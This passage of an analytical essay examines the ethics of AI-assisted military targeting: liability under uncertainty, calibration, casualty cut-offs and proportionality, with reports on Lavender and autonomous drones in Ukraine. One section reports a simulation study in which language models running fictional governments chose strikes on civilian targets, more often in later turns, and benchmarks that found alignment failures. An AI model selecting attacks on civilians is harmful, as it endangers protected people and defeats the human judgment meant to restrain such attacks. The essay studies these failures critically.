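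Lazar's view awkwardly implies that an army could make its officers' mistakes less wrong by buying overconfident software. For Lazar, the probabilities that matter are the ones the killer sincerely holds, provided that they are sane. Suppose a program gives a 99% probability that a target is liable when the evidence supports only 60%, and the officer trusts it. If the target turns out to be innocent, the killing is less wrong than if the program had given the correct figure. Lazar could reply that anyone who knowingly bought such software shows the disrespect that the officer did not, but that is a judgment about the buyer rather than the strike. And if an autonomous weapon selects the target, it is hard to say whose attitude to the victim would count.

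### What the weighing leaves unsolved

Lazar acknowledges several problems for his own approach, including one about adding up small benefits. Many people who believe in rights think that curing any number of headaches could never justify letting someone die. Uncertainty makes this view hard to maintain. If the person might survive without treatment, the headaches count in the cases where he survives, and enough of them could outweigh the risk to his life. A targeting program might likewise add up tiny gains for thousands of soldiers, such as slightly shorter patrols, until they outweighed a 10% chance of killing an innocent man. Lazar thinks a more complicated principle could prevent this.

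Standard decision theory also requires people to choose the act with the highest expected value, which would often mean sacrificing themselves for a slightly better result. Lazar proposes that people may choose a worse act if the better one would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from them. This exemption could hardly apply to a drone, which has no life to lose, but its designers would have to decide whether the drone could choose a worse act to spare the army's soldiers such a sacrifice.

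It is also unsettled which probabilities a judge should use. They could be the ones a person holds, the ones her evidence supports, or the ones she would have if she had done the research morality requires. Lazar finds the last option plausible but possibly circular, because someone must first work out how much research morality requires. Sometimes there is no precise probability. Neither a soldier nor a program can give an exact chance that the soldier's war is just if the answer depends on secrets his government keeps.

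### A thousand decisions

Suppose an army kills 1,000 people, each of whom is 95% likely to be liable. Every killing passes the 0.91 test, yet about 50 of the dead will not have been liable. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64, and the chance that it is zero is negligible. The army can't say that it merely risked killing innocent people, because it knew that it would.

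By the formula, the whole campaign is as justified as each strike. With *B* at 1 and *A* at 10, the 950 correct killings avert 950 units of harm and the 50 mistaken ones do 500. But the calculation assumes that the last killing does as much good as the first. If the enemy would have surrendered after 600 killings, the other 400 averted little or no harm, and about 20 of those 400 people were innocent. Lazar notes that choices can seem permissible one at a time and impermissible together, or the reverse, and thinks moral philosophy still needs a theory of such sequences. An officer who sees one file at a time would find it hard to tell when this happens.

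An average can also hide weak cases. If the army attacks everyone it considers more than 80% likely to be liable, the average probability might still be 95%, but a man at 81% fails the test. His own probability is what matters, and the army's greater confidence about other people doesn't raise it.

### Doubt about which account is right

So far the doubt has been about facts. Suppose the officer is 95% sure that a man is an enemy conscript who will fight in an unjust war, but is unsure which account of liability is correct. He gives 70% of his credence to accounts such as McMahan's, on which this is enough to make the man liable. The other 30% goes to accounts on which a conscript who believes his government's story is not liable. Multiplying the two figures gives

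0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67

The officer's confidence that the conscript is liable is well above 0.91 if only factual doubt counts, but below it if moral doubt counts too. Whether the conscript may be killed could therefore depend on whether the officer is right to multiply the factual and moral probabilities.

The product assumes that the man is certainly not liable on the remaining accounts. But he may have seen through the story and volunteered anyway, which would make him liable on the culpability account too. The full calculation multiplies the credence in each account by the probability that he is liable on that account, and adds the results. If there is a 20% chance that he is to blame, the total becomes 0.665 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.73. Killing him may also be a more serious wrong on some accounts than on others. On Bazargan's account, killing someone who is partly liable wrongs him less than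 killing a bystander, and there is no agreed scale for comparing a wrong on one theory with a wrong on another.

Harman (2015) rejects this approach, arguing that people should do what morality actually requires, whatever their moral doubts. If those doubts affected what people ought to do, someone convinced of a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, and Harman thinks he is not. On her view, the 70% does not affect what the officer should do. If the culpability account is true, he must spare the blameless conscript even if he gives that account only 5% of his credence.

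Her argument works well against a fanatic who is certain that massacre is right, but it is less convincing against someone whose doubts lead him to spare a man, since he isn't using them to excuse killing. It is also little help to a software designer, because even if morality requires applying the correct account, as it may, the designer doesn't know which account that is.

Underwood also reports the view that moral doubt can be set aside because ignorance of a moral principle doesn't make it permissible to break it. But he argues that even a soldier who knows the principles still has some moral doubt. For instance, the soldier may not know how to compare intentionally killing ten liable enemies with letting 20 of them die.

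If the officer instead acts on whichever account he finds most likely, his decision again depends on how he divides the possibilities. Suppose he gives the culpability account 40% of his credence and McMahan's account 60%. He would then act on McMahan's account. But if he divides McMahan's account into two versions that differ about foreseeable risk, each with 30%, he would act on the culpability account, although his confidence that the conscript is liable hasn't changed.

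If the officer does multiply, 0.67 means a 70% chance that about 950 of every 1,000 such conscripts are liable and a 30% chance that none are. It isn't a forecast that 670 are. Lazar gives a simple case with the same structure. A villain will either flip a coin, killing both Alf and Betty on heads and nobody on tails, or roll a die, killing Alf on an even number and Betty on an odd one. One person dies on average either way, but someone who is averse to risk will choose the die because its worst outcome is better. Lazar thinks people should be more averse to risk when the worst outcome is very bad. If so, moral doubt should count for more than an equal amount of factual doubt in a long campaign, because it could make every killing wrong at once. Software should therefore report the moral and factual probabilities separately, since 0.67 alone would hide this difference.

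### How many mistakes to tolerate

A threshold of certainty applies to a single decision, but an army that wants to buy a system also needs a standard for its errors over thousands of decisions. The army could require the system to do no worse than human soldiers, which is roughly Arkin's test. It could instead set a fixed limit on errors, or demand as few as possible.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) apply the engineering idea of a "tolerance level" to autonomous weapons. A tolerance level is the reliability that a product's users can reasonably demand given the cost and the danger. Engineers don't build a bridge to survive every conceivable flood, for example. For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they meet their level. One patient's hallucinations don't show that a malaria drug is too dangerous, because that depends on how many other patients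 have them. Simpson and Müller ask whether an autonomous weapon's tolerance level must be zero errors, or whether the weapon might permissibly attack, say, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants.

The case for zero is that the weapon protects its owner's soldiers by imposing a new risk on foreign civilians, who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman to explain why a lower death toll might not make this fair. Each of 20 million people faces a one in 500,000 chance of death. One policy halves the risk for everyone, which leaves 20 expected deaths. Another almost eliminates it for 19 million people but raises it to one in 100,000 for the other million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives by putting a minority in greater danger. Lenman concludes that precautions must aim at the safety of each person affected.

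Simpson and Müller reply that war with autonomous weapons should be compared with war fought entirely by humans, not with peace. A new dam could burst and drown the villagers below it, but they still benefit if it lowers their overall risk of drowning. They conclude that an army may use autonomous weapons only if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force and that risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

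Their first condition is stricter than it may look, because it concerns the danger to civilians rather than the error rate per attack. Soldiers who make 100 attacks and are wrong in 10% of them kill ten people by mistake. A machine that is wrong only 2% of the time, but makes attacks so easy that the army carries out 1,000, kills 20. Lenman's principle makes the condition stricter still. A classifier might halve civilian deaths across a city but double the danger to young men in one district, because their age and address resemble those of fighters. Those young men would be in the position of Lenman's unlucky million.

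The three standards can lead to different decisions. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 20 people in a district, a new drone would wrongly kill 19, and adding a second sensor to the drone would reduce that to five. A rule that the machine must do no worse than soldiers allows the drone without the sensor. A ceiling of ten wrongful deaths requires the sensor, but it would also let an army accept ten when it could reduce the number to two. A duty of precaution requires the army to do whatever is feasible, but people can still disagree about how much it must spend.

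Haque argues that individual soldiers have a duty of precaution. They must accept whatever risk is necessary to reach the required certainty, and hold their fire if they can't or won't accept it. They must also take further precautions unless the added risk to themselves would be substantially greater than the added protection for civilians. A drone has no crew on board to endanger, so its operators can seldom use that exception unless they are protecting troops on the ground.

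### Whether the stated confidence can be trusted

All these calculations rely on the probability that the software gives. The software is calibrated if about 95 of every 100 people it rates as 95% likely to be liable really are. If only 80 are, 1,000 strikes on people with that rating will kill about 200 who are not liable, instead of 50. The share who are liable will then be 0.80, well below the 0.91 threshold, even though the software rates each person above it.

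To check calibration, testers sort past judgments by stated confidence and compare each group with what turned out to be true. They need about 300 cases in a row without an error to be reasonably sure that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, because a system with a 1% error rate would have such a run about 5% of the time. To be as sure that the error rate is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. The cases must also resemble the ones in which the army will use the system. A system calibrated in a camp where half the people are fighters will be badly overconfident in a city where one person in 100 is a fighter.

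In war, it is hard to check reliably whether the software judged correctly. An army may never find out who it killed, and if it records every dead man as a fighter, the software will appear to have made no mistakes. The moral part of the judgment has no known answers to check against, so nobody can look up how often people with 70% credence in McMahan's account have turned out to be right about conscripts.

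Good calibration isn't enough either. If 1% of a city's residents are liable, a program that gives every resident a 1% chance of being liable is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a judge tell which residents are liable.

People can be overconfident too. Just Security discusses a strike on a suspected Islamic State site where surveillance had shown unarmed men opening a gate. The military reasoned that fighters at such sites hide their weapons, so the footage was consistent with a military target. But the footage was equally consistent with a civilian one. Evidence that is equally likely either way should not change *p*, yet a report on the strike claimed the surveillance had provided "a level of confidence". A well-designed program would avoid this particular mistake because it would have to compare how likely the footage was if the target was military and if it was civilian.

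### Declining to answer

The formula covers only two options, but the officer can often wait or ask for more evidence. Suppose further surveillance would settle whether the man is liable, with an expected loss of *W* from the chance that he escapes or hurts someone in the meantime and from any other harm of waiting. Waiting is better than killing him now if *W* < (1 − *p*)*A*, and better than letting him go if *W* < *pB*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 1 and *W* at 0.2, the officer should wait whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.98. The option of waiting therefore raises the probability of liability required for killing from 0.91 to 0.98.

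A system can support this by abstaining, which means returning "unsure" instead of the likelier answer. This helps only if the system detects its own uncertainty, and a classifier can be very confident about a case unlike any in its training. The army must also treat "unsure" as a reason not to attack. An officer with a quota of targets may approve the doubtful names himself, and because they are the hard cases, he will probably make more mistakes with them than his usual record suggests.

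More surveillance can't settle moral doubt, so waiting doesn't help. An officer who abstains from judging a man's liability because of moral doubt has to either spare him or justify killing him on grounds other than liability.

### The same mistake in every copy

The estimate of 36 to 64 mistakes in 1,000 killings assumed that the errors were independent, but copies of one program make correlated errors. If the correlation between any two errors is only 0.1, on a scale where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, the average number of mistakes is still 50, but the typical deviation from it rises from about 7 to about 69. The army might make very few mistakes for several campaigns and then kill 200 innocent people in the next.

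Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If three judges are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. Three copies of one program given the same file will be wrong about 5% of the time, however often they agree. Adding a human judge helps less if she reads a summary that the program wrote.

Soldiers share some errors too, but many of their mistakes about particular people are unrelated to one another. An army could make its programs' mistakes less alike by using programs from different developers, trained on different data. It could also suspend every copy of a program after a set number of confirmed mistakes, much as regulators ground a type of aircraft after a crash. Someone would have to investigate the strikes while the program is still in use.

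## How much harm is proportionate

An officer who is sure that a man is liable to harm still has to decide how much. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan imagines someone who can avoid a vicious pinch only by killing the person about to pinch her. She must put up with the pinch, even though the pincher is to blame. Defensive harm can be greater than the harm it prevents. McMahan thinks a torturer can be liable to death if nothing else will stop him, even when death is worse than the torture. But there is always a limit, and McMahan says that nobody has ever been liable to years of continuous torture.

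### Degrees of liability

On McMahan's account, the ceiling rises with the person's responsibility for the threat. Lazar illustrates this with a theft. A is trying to take a precious vase that belongs to B, who has four ways to stop him:

- Bottle: she breaks a bottle over his head. This is certain to work and leaves her unhurt.
- Tackle: she brings him down with a rugby tackle. This is also certain to work and hurts him less, but it leaves her bruised.
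- Kick: she kicks his shins. This hurts him least and her not at all, but it is less likely to work.
- Grab: she lunges for the vase, knowing that she will knock over a bottle, which will hit his head as hard as in the first option.

If A is a culpable thief, B may use the bottle. If he is responsible but not to blame, perhaps because a dealer tricked him into thinking the vase is his, B should kick him rather than hit him with the bottle, even though this makes her more likely to lose the vase. She may also have to choose the tackle and bear some of the harm herself, though probably not if it would injure her badly. If her only options are the bottle and the grab, she may have to choose the grab, because McMahan regards intended harm as more serious than harm done as a side effect. If the kick is as likely to work as the bottle, B must kick A however culpable he is, because hurting him more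 would gain her nothing.

Knowing only that A is liable would not help B choose among the four options. A program would also need to estimate how responsible A is, and somebody would have to decide how much extra risk to the vase a given excuse justifies.

Jonathan Quong rejects this sliding scale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dave and Eric are each about to commit an equally violent mugging. Dave has no excuse, while Eric is acting under mild coercion. Quong finds it implausible that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's. He concludes that the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat, not on the attacker's culpability. This would make a machine's task easier, because it is usually easier to see what someone is about to do than why. But Eric's excuse is only slight. It is less clear that a soldier who volunteered to burn villages and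 a conscript thoroughly deceived by his government are liable to the same harm.

### Necessary harm can be disproportionate

McMahan tests proportionality by comparing a defensive act with doing nothing about the threat, so even the mildest way of averting a threat can be disproportionate. Suppose enemy soldiers hold a building of minor military value, and the only way to capture it intact is to release a gas that will kill them after a week of agony. The agony is therefore necessary, but McMahan thinks it may be disproportionate even if the soldiers are liable to death. The attackers would have to do without the building if the harm were disproportionate, whereas they could still capture it by gentler means if the harm were merely unnecessary.

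Necessity is hard to apply because the less harmful option may also be less likely to work. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) considers a defender who can kill his attacker, with a 90% chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 50% chance. If he always had to choose the least harmful option that might work, he would have to disarm her even if that had only a 10% chance of success. If he could always choose the most effective proportionate option, he could kill her even if disarming her had an 85% chance.

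Lazar concludes that the defender must compare his options in pairs, rather than apply a fixed threshold, and ask whether the extra protection justifies the extra harm. Each option can be written as [harm inflicted, harm averted], with both figures adjusted for probability and moral weight. If the choice is between [10, 10] and [15, 14], the second option inflicts five more units to avert four more, so it is unnecessary. A program could easily do this subtraction, but somebody must first judge how much less an attacker's injuries count than a bystander's, because the units already include that judgment.

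Lazar also ties necessity to what a reasonable person could judge from the available evidence. If a hidden button under a defender's desk would raise a barrier, but he has no way of knowing about it, shooting his attacker can still be necessary. Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available, which matters for an army with a large database. If the army's records show that a capture team is two streets away, but its targeting program never searches those records, the army can hardly claim that it had no evidence of a less harmful option.

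Sometimes the less harmful option is to harm a different person. In *Distributive Justice for Aggressors*, Tomlin (2020) describes two unconnected attackers who are equally responsible. Stopping either will make the other give up. The victim can stop the first with 10 units of harm or the second with 20, so she should harm the first. She can't learn that she must spare the second by examining him alone, because the reason is that stopping the first takes less harm. If necessity is part of liability, as McMahan believes, whether one person is liable can depend on how much harm it would take to stop another. A program that assesses people one at a time would miss this.

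### Rodin's fourteen factors

Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, denies that liability and narrow proportionality are separate questions at all. On his view, someone is liable to a harm exactly when that harm would be narrowly proportionate in the circumstances. He lists fourteen factors that determine this, eight about the person who threatens harm and six about the defender:

| Factor | Person who threatens harm | Defender |
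|---|---|---|
| Size | How bad the threatened harm is | How bad the defensive harm is |
| Probability | Whether the harm will occur without defence | Whether the defence will avert it |
| Responsibility | For the threatened harm | For the threatened harm |
| Intention | Whether the person means to cause the harm | Whether the defender means to cause the harm |
| Doing or allowing | Whether the person causes the harm or lets it happen | Whether the defender causes the harm or lets it happen |
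| Special duties | Aggravating circumstances, such as an existing duty of care | Any existing duty of care |
| Justification | Whether the threatened harm is justified | |
| Closeness | How near the person is to the harm in time and in the causal chain | |

Software might estimate size, probability and closeness in time. Most of the other factors on the list require moral judgment or knowledge of someone's mind, and the list includes no weights for combining them.

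Rodin argues that lesser-evil justifications draw on the same factors as liability but use them differently. If killing a villain is the only way to save his victim, he is liable to be killed. Each villain would still be liable if fifty attacked her, and a villain would be no less liable if he were a famous surgeon on whom five innocent patients depended. In a lesser-evil case, a man running to save an infant from a cliff edge knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. If the bystander were a surgeon and the bruises would keep him from operating, the harm to his patients would count against knocking him over.

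For Rodin, judging liability means comparing the conduct of the people in the conflict, whereas judging a lesser-evil justification means comparing outcomes for everyone. Using a single total of harm done and prevented for both would therefore give the wrong answer to at least one.

### When the threat is only probable

A defender rarely knows exactly how much harm an attacker will do. The obvious solution is to multiply each possible harm by its probability and compare the expected harm with the expected good. This seems reasonable for property. In Rodin's example, your faulty watering system is certain to do $100 of damage to my carpet, and I may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it. If the chance of damage to my carpet were only 10%, I could justify less damage to the system.

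In *Violence in proportion* (2025), Tomlin argues that this simple calculation is flawed. Suppose death counts as 100 and a broken finger as 1. One attacker is certain to break Dana's finger. Another is about to fire a gun with 100 chambers and one bullet at her head. The expected harm is 1 in both cases, and she can stop either man only by killing him. It seems she must let the first man break her finger but may kill the second.

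One possible explanation is that killing a man to save a finger is sure to be disproportionate, while killing the gunman is proportionate if the loaded chamber was about to fire. This difference is lost when the harm is averaged over the possible outcomes. Rodin also thinks people may use lethal force to stop a game of Russian roulette in which only one of ten chambers is loaded, but he explains it differently. He thinks the permitted force can rise and fall with the risk when money can make up for the harm, as with a ruined carpet, but that a minimum threshold applies when the risk is of death, because money can't make up for that.

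Some risks must fall below that threshold, because a careful driver approaching a crossing also imposes a tiny chance of death on pedestrians, and they may not shoot him. Rodin could point out that the driver, unlike the gunman, has a good reason for taking the risk. But a designer would still need to know where the threshold lies, and would have to treat the risk the gunman imposes separately from the doubt about whether he is liable at all.

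A targeting program that ranked people by expected harm could give a youth who is certain to break a soldier's finger with a stone the same score as a mortar crew with a 1 in 100 chance of killing a villager. The officer using the program needs to see the possible injuries and their probabilities separately.

### A thousand attackers who are barely responsible

McMahan's *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* presents a different puzzle, about how many attackers a victim may kill. In its imaginary case, a thousand people will attack one innocent victim in rapid succession, and she will survive only if she kills them all. If they are fully culpable, most people would probably let her. But if each is like the careful driver, responsible for the threat only because he took a small, permissible risk, killing all thousand to save one life seems wrong.

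It is hard to explain why. If one such driver is liable to death, the comparison between him and the victim seems the same however many other drivers there are. The philosopher Frances Kamm accepts that if each killing is proportionate on its own, all of them together are proportionate too.

Rodin answers that all thousand may be liable, but that the total harm of killing them outweighs the reasons for doing so. McMahan objects that if we count only how much harm the killers would suffer, a culpable killer's death counts as much as a careful driver's, so Rodin's limit would also protect the thousand culpable killers. Rodin replies that harm to a liable person counts for less, but McMahan thinks that responsibility was already counted in determining how much harm the person is liable to.

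A second answer builds on Bazargan's view that such a driver is liable to only part of the harm of death. Each extra driver adds to the harm that only a lesser-evil justification could cover, while the good of saving the victim stays the same. McMahan objects that this approach would forbid killing even one driver. Suppose the driver is liable to 90% of the harm of death, and he and the victim would each lose fifty years of good life. The remaining 10% is equivalent to five years. McMahan doubts that one could take even half a year from a bystander, as a side effect, to save the victim's fifty. But his objection depends heavily on how much greater the gain must be than the harm. If a gain ten times as great were enough, saving fifty years would just justify taking five.

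McMahan therefore proposes a further limit, "proportionality in the aggregate", which takes account of how many people would die and how responsible each is. He offers no formula and relies on the intuition that a thousand is too many. In the Falklands War, British forces killed about 650 Argentine soldiers to keep islands with 1,800 inhabitants. McMahan thinks killing another 100,000 would have been disproportionate. He accepts that an aggressor could exploit the limit by sending enough conscripts, just as it could by using enough innocent people as shields.

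This is another reason an army can't rely on a program that judges each name separately. The program could approve the hundred-thousandth conscript for the same reasons as the first.

### Harm to people who are not liable

Wide proportionality is much stricter, because harm to a bystander has to prevent something substantially worse. *The Limits of Self-Defense* applies this to a victim who can save her own life only in a way that will also kill one bystander. She may not do so, because his death would be about as bad as hers. McMahan argues that Bernard Goetz broke both limits when he shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car in 1984, because he used far too much force against them and put the other passengers at excessive risk.

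McMahan is less sure what to say about people who are slightly liable. Taxpayers in a country fighting an unjust war may be liable to small harms, such as those that economic sanctions cause. If harming someone beyond their liability is easier to justify than harming someone who isn't liable at all, then killing those taxpayers becomes easier to justify. McMahan calls this implication disturbing. One solution is to make the loss of protection grow with liability, so that people who are very slightly liable would lose hardly any. A program that gave every adult in an enemy city a small responsibility score would need a safeguard like this, or it could give less weight to the deaths of the whole adult population.

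Additional Protocol I codifies wide proportionality by banning attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to" the military advantage anticipated. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged on the evidence available beforehand, so it can break the rule even if by luck it kills nobody. The Protocol also contains a version of necessity. As Lazar explains, when several objectives offer a similar advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

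### What software can estimate and what it must be told

Applying the legal rule takes a forecast and a valuation. The forecast is the number of civilians whom an attack will probably kill. If *q*ᵢ is the chance that person *i* is in the building, and *d*ᵢ is the chance that the blast kills them if they are, the expected number of deaths is

*E* = Σ *q*ᵢ*d*ᵢ

If five civilians live in the building, and each has an 80% chance of being at home and a 50% chance of dying if at home, the expected number of civilian deaths, *E*, is 2. Software could estimate these probabilities from film, phone signals and the building's materials. The estimates could be badly wrong, but better evidence could correct them.

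The valuation is the exchange rate between civilian lives and military advantage. If *V* is the advantage on some scale, and *k* is the number of expected civilian deaths that one unit of advantage can justify, an attack is proportionate only if

*E* ≤ *kV*

Software might help forecast part of *V*, such as how many rockets a launcher would fire before the end of the war. But no sensor can detect *k*, and the Protocol doesn't specify it. A program could infer a rate from past attacks, but that rate would reflect all the deaths commanders had accepted, including those they should not have. A language model that isn't given *k* still relies on some rate, at least implicitly, when it calls an attack proportionate, even if nobody chose that rate.

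McMahan believes that proportionality is a moral fact that people discover rather than design. If he is right, an army can't make a rate correct by adopting it, though its software still needs one.

### Fixing the rate in advance

One way to give software a limit is to set a casualty cut-off value, the largest number of expected civilian deaths at which officers may approve an attack themselves. Above that number, they must call off the attack or ask a more senior commander.

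A cut-off has advantages. Someone with authority can choose it before anybody knows who the target is, so an officer who wants to kill a particular man can't quietly raise his own limit. Officers with different instincts also have to follow the same rule. Courts and legislators can examine a written number, whereas a rate implicit in a trained model is hard to find. If the number proves too high, the army can lower it in every copy of the program at once.

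The main objection to a cut-off is that it compares *E* with a fixed number, while proportionality compares it with the advantage of the particular attack. Suppose that killing a man who repairs radios would justify at most one civilian death, and stopping a crew that is about to shell a town would justify at most twelve. A cut-off of five is wrong for both. The officer can refer the attack on the crew to a senior commander, who may approve it. But nobody will review an attack that kills the radio repairer and four of his neighbours, because it falls below the limit.

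Setting a higher cut-off for more important targets would help, but the army would probably have to sort targets by something simple, such as rank. Rank is a poor guide to what a particular attack will achieve, because a general may have lost his command and a junior technician may be the only person who can launch a missile.

The expected number of civilian deaths can be misleading. An average of five could mean that five people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 5% chance of killing 100. Errors about liability also distort the number. Suppose an attack would kill seven civilians asleep in a house. If a classifier wrongly labels two of them as fighters, the expected number of civilian deaths falls to five, and the attack passes. The same mistake makes the attack look more useful, because it seems to kill two fighters.

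Deaths within the cut-off can still be unnecessary. If a targeted man's wife and three children leave home at eight every morning, an attack at midnight could kill all four of them and still be within a limit of five, but waiting until nine could save them.

These problems are less serious if the cut-off can only forbid attacks and never authorise them. Officers would still have to judge whether the deaths were proportionate to the advantage, and whether waiting or using a smaller weapon would spare lives. The software could check the number and suggest alternatives. But officers who see that an attack is within the limit may treat that as permission, especially if they have many other attacks to review.

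A limit on each attack also does not limit the total deaths in a campaign. A thousand attacks with five expected civilian deaths each would kill about 5,000 civilians. McMahan notes that traditional just war theorists weigh the civilian deaths from a single attack against its military advantage, but weigh those from the whole war against the importance of the just cause. A war can therefore be disproportionate even if every attack in it is proportionate. To detect this, commanders would need a running total of civilian deaths and a judgment of how many their cause could justify.

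## What tests and wartime use have shown

An army can set a casualty limit for its software, but it also needs to know which targets the software will propose. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested this by having language models run the governments in a fictional war.

### Ninety simulated crises

Every run began after a country called Oceana had attacked its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, while four other countries were deciding how to respond. A single model controlled all six governments for 14 turns. On each turn, a government could take up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from peace talks to air strikes. The model then received a summary of what every government had done. Drinkall did 30 runs with each of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, setting ten of each model's runs in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and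 ten in the Middle East.

Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Drinkall labelled five of the targets military, such as an airbase, and five civilian, such as a hospital. The other five were "dual-use", meaning they serve both soldiers and civilians, as a railway station does. Drinkall counted any strike on a civilian target as a breach of the rule of distinction, but counted dual-use strikes separately because they can be lawful.

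Each type of civilian or dual-use target also had a fixed casualty value, which was the average number of civilians killed in three of the deadliest attacks on such targets between 2015 and 2024. The value was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 221 for a residential area of a city.

| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a strike on a civilian target | 16.7% | About a third | 66.7% |
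| Civilian strikes per run | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |
| Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| Average casualty value, turns 10–14 | 23.3 | 22.0 | 37.4 |
| Share of turns 10–14 with a civilian strike | 12.7% | 16.0% | 47.3% |

Across the three models, the average casualty value of the civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The share of turns with a civilian strike rose from 2.5% to 25.3%. Civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region, though Gemini and Llama hit more dual-use targets in some regions than in others. The number of strikes per run differed significantly only between Gemini and Llama.

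The models almost certainly did not choose the civilian targets by mistake, because the list described the refugee camp as a settlement of displaced people and warned that striking it would cause extensive civilian harm. The experiment therefore tested whether the models would attack civilians, rather than whether they could recognise them. Six governments each took three actions on each of 14 turns, making 252 actions in a full run, so even Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were only about 1.4% of the total. But a planning officer who received 252 suggestions from such a model would still have to catch and reject three or four attacks on civilians.

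It is less clear that the models would give a real officer the same advice. The instructions described Oceana as an aggressor ready to escalate, and a model might bomb a hospital because it is playing that part. Drinkall breaks the results down by model and region but not by country, so they don't show whether Oceana launched most of these strikes. Drinkall also acknowledges that listing so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline, so we don't know whether officers playing the same game would have done better or worse.

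The casualty values rose because the models moved on to kinds of target where past attacks had killed more people, so the rise does not show that a model weighed 28 deaths against some military gain. Military strikes had no casualty value, so bombing a barracks beside a block of flats would have added nothing to the average. The values are also rough, and the paper gives a refugee camp 86 in one list and 64 in another.

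### Tests from 2026

Newer models have replaced all three of these, and researchers have since published broader tests. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions based on conflicts since the Second World War and found severe gaps in their abilities. Open-source models reasoned much worse when the terrain was complex or one side was far stronger than the other. Reliability also depended on how much information was missing and whether engineers had compressed the model to run on smaller hardware, as an army might to fit one into a vehicle.

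*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 commercial and open-source models on 519 prompts based on the US military's law of war, rules of engagement and ethics regulations, and recorded whether each model answered correctly or refused. Results varied substantially between models, and the paper reported "systematic failures in alignment".

Both tests show that armies shouldn't treat language models as interchangeable. A model can also state a rule correctly and still break it during a long plan. The models Drinkall tested became much more likely to attack civilians in later turns, which a test made of separate questions would not detect. An experiment that Drinkall cites has the same limitation. Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and counted the refusals, but it is easier for a model to refuse an order to bomb a hospital than to notice that its own plan has come to require bombing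 one.

Testers also have to run a model more than once. In Drinkall's study, Gemini attacked no civilian target in 25 of its 30 runs, so a tester who ran it only once would have had an 83% chance of seeing no such attacks.

### Lavender's scores

Lavender, which scored residents of Gaza for suspected membership of an armed group, is the clearest known case of software that judged named people in a war. Most of what the public knows about how officers used it comes from *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a +972 Magazine article based on the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the 90% accuracy figure came from checking a sample of several hundred names by hand. They also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure that the target was a man.

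The largest number of people that Fortune's sources mentioned was 37,000. If one name in ten was wrong, a list that long would include about 3,700 people who did not belong to any armed group. Spending twenty seconds on each name would take one analyst about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. Checking the target's sex could catch women whom the software had listed by mistake, but not men.

The army denied that it worked this way. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Gault (2026) writes in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War* that the military told journalists it had not thoroughly vetted Lavender's lists, but that admission came from individual officers, not the official reply. Both accounts can be true if the directives existed and hurried officers ignored them. Nobody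 outside the army has been able to check the 90% figure.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), ten drones killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 without a person choosing the final target. The drones reportedly cut their communications link and searched for targets with onboard AI. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and its official position is that it has no systems that select and attack targets without human involvement.

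Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reports at least two deaths and quotes Kokhanovskyy on the selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If he is right, a person judged the area and left the drones to judge what was in it. The quotation suggests that the drones' ability to tell soldiers from others mattered very little, because their operators expected everyone there to be a legitimate target. Wood would accept such a weapon in roughly this situation, provided that the operators had good evidence that there were no civilians in the area. But the drones would also have had to spare a soldier who was surrendering, and there is no public evidence of whether they could. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a data link may leave no video or operator logs to examine afterwards.

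The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from such a weapon. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts believe the drones were autonomous because they carried cameras but no antennas, flew in a group of about six without sending radio signals, and had small Nvidia computers inside. The computer from the drone that killed the three people was unencrypted, so the experts could see its stored images of the terrain and the kinds of target it had learned to recognise.

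On this account, an operator chose the petrol station and the drone chose what to hit there, probably the propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says that the drone failed to clear a building and blew up near people sheltering. The software was apparently looking for tanks and didn't mistake the student for a soldier. Even a perfect propane-tank detector would have left the students and drivers nearby in just as much danger, so the person who sent the drone to a petrol station had to consider them before launch. The evidence comes from one side in the war, though the reporters photographed the computers in the wreckage of two similar drones.

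### Target lists in Iran

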